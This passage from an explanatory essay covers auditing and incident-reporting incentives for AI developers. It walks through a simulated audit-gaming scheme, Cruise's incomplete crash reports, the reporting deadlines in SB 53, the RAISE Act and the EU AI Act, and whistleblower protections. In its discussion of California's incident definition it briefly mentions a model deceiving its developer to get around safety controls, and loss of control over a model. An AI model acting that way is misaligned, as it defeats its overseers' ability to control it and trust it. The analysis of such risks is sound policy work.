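The developer must also declare what people use its system for, and it can misreport that as well. Say an assistant fails at 2% of letters and 10% of tax questions, and people use it equally for both, so its overall failure rate is 6%. If the developer declares that 80% of the work is letters, the rate appears to be 3.6%. deVadoss would compare the declaration with real traffic and penalise any difference. In simulations without a penalty, systems that should have failed passed about 46% of the time. With a penalty weighted at ten times the value of a certificate, they passed about 0.2% of the time. The developer, like the evaluator, can still gain from small lies, but only by hiding a small part of the truth.

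As with repeated test runs, a developer can keep applying until a bad system passes by luck. An error budget limits such mistakes across all applications. deVadoss simulated 24 applications in a row, about 70% of them from good systems. The bad systems failed at exactly the 5% limit, which makes them especially hard to catch.

| Rule for repeated applications | Good systems that pass | Chance of at least one wrong pass |
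|---|---|---|
| Use the same standard every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted chance of error each time | 21% | 1% |
| Spend from an error budget that grows with each pass | 92% | 34% |

Halving prevents almost all wrong passes, but it soon becomes so strict that good systems can't pass either. The growing budget limits the share of certificates that are wrong, not the chance of ever issuing a wrong one. In this simulation it did slightly worse than using the same standard every time, even on the share of wrong certificates. Its advantage is a guarantee that would still hold if most applicants were bad.

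Rare uses are harder to audit. If 1% of tasks fail 15% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time, the system passes an audit of 400 tasks 85% of the time. Checking the 1% properly would take about 31,200 tasks. Requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than that, so this method is better for checking everyday reliability than dangerous capabilities.

All of deVadoss's experiments are synthetic, and none tested a real AI model. The proposal also depends on independent adjudication, because a developer that controlled the decisions about which tasks had failed could corrupt the audit no matter how well the auditor had sealed the sample.

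### What Cruise left out

In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, a division of General Motors, gave several authorities an incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

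The next day, Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. But its written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report on 11 October. Cruise did not submit a complete report until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* adds that Cruise employees had also tried to show NHTSA the video on a call, but technical problems kept the dragging from being shown.

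California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the cars, also met Cruise that day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the footage the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging only from another agency, which Bloomberg News reports was NHTSA. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, backed the DMV.

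The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, heard about the crash in a phone call that also left out the dragging. Its staff asked for the video on 5 October and received it on the 19th. Five days later, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) calls this misleading.

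| Authority | What it imposed |
|---|---|
| DMV | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million in September 2024, and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | A $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, and a three-year agreement under which they could still prosecute |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. The Public Utilities Commission's share was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum it could impose. But the commission's earlier ruling also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence and treats each day as a separate offence. If that law had applied, the commission could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million for the 15 days.

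Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more. It halted driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

The suspension may still have been a weak incentive for honesty. The DMV said it imposed the suspension both because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so an honest account of the dragging might have led to a suspension too. Only the extra punishment for hiding something gives a company a reason to disclose it.

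The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for disclosing its internal investigation and offering to cooperate, although it did so only after learning that the government was already investigating. Leniency at that stage can help investigators, but it does little to encourage companies to come forward before anyone suspects them.

Cruise's omission came to light because two agencies compared what they had seen. If three agencies each have a 30% chance of spotting an omission and share what they find, the company has a 66% chance of being caught. But the authorities in the Cruise case all knew there had been a crash. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the 2026 breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, raises a more basic problem, because a government that doesn't know about a breach can't ask for the records or compare accounts.

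### Deadlines for bad news

Laws on incident reporting try to solve this problem by making silence itself a violation once a deadline has passed.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
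| The EU's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that haven't signed still have to report, but without these fixed deadlines.

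The American fines are small compared with what a large developer could gain by staying silent. If hiding an incident were worth $60 million, California would have to prove more than 60 violations before the fines outweighed the gain. A developer might still obey because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws.

California's definition of an incident also leaves gaps. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of a loss of control over a model. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would therefore not have to report many of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues want reported. The European code is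 broader here because it covers the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify a foreign government affected by an incident. California's time limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives the developer a reason not to look too hard. A duty to publish test results can discourage testing in the same way.

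### Employees who know

Regulators can't penalise a missed reporting deadline if they never hear about the incident, so they often depend on employees to tell them. Suppose 20 employees know that a developer has hidden a result, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 46%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to about 9.5%, just below the 10% needed to deter the €60 million deception in the first example.

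California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who came across a hidden result, would have to rely on more general laws.

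New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general labour law provides some. That law covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and in a dispute the employer must prove it didn't punish someone for reporting. But the directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so an employee who believes a lawful practice is dangerous may have no protection. It protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

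These laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar share of a €600 million fine would be at least €60 million. But 30% of California's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company.

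Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. Senate Bill 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.
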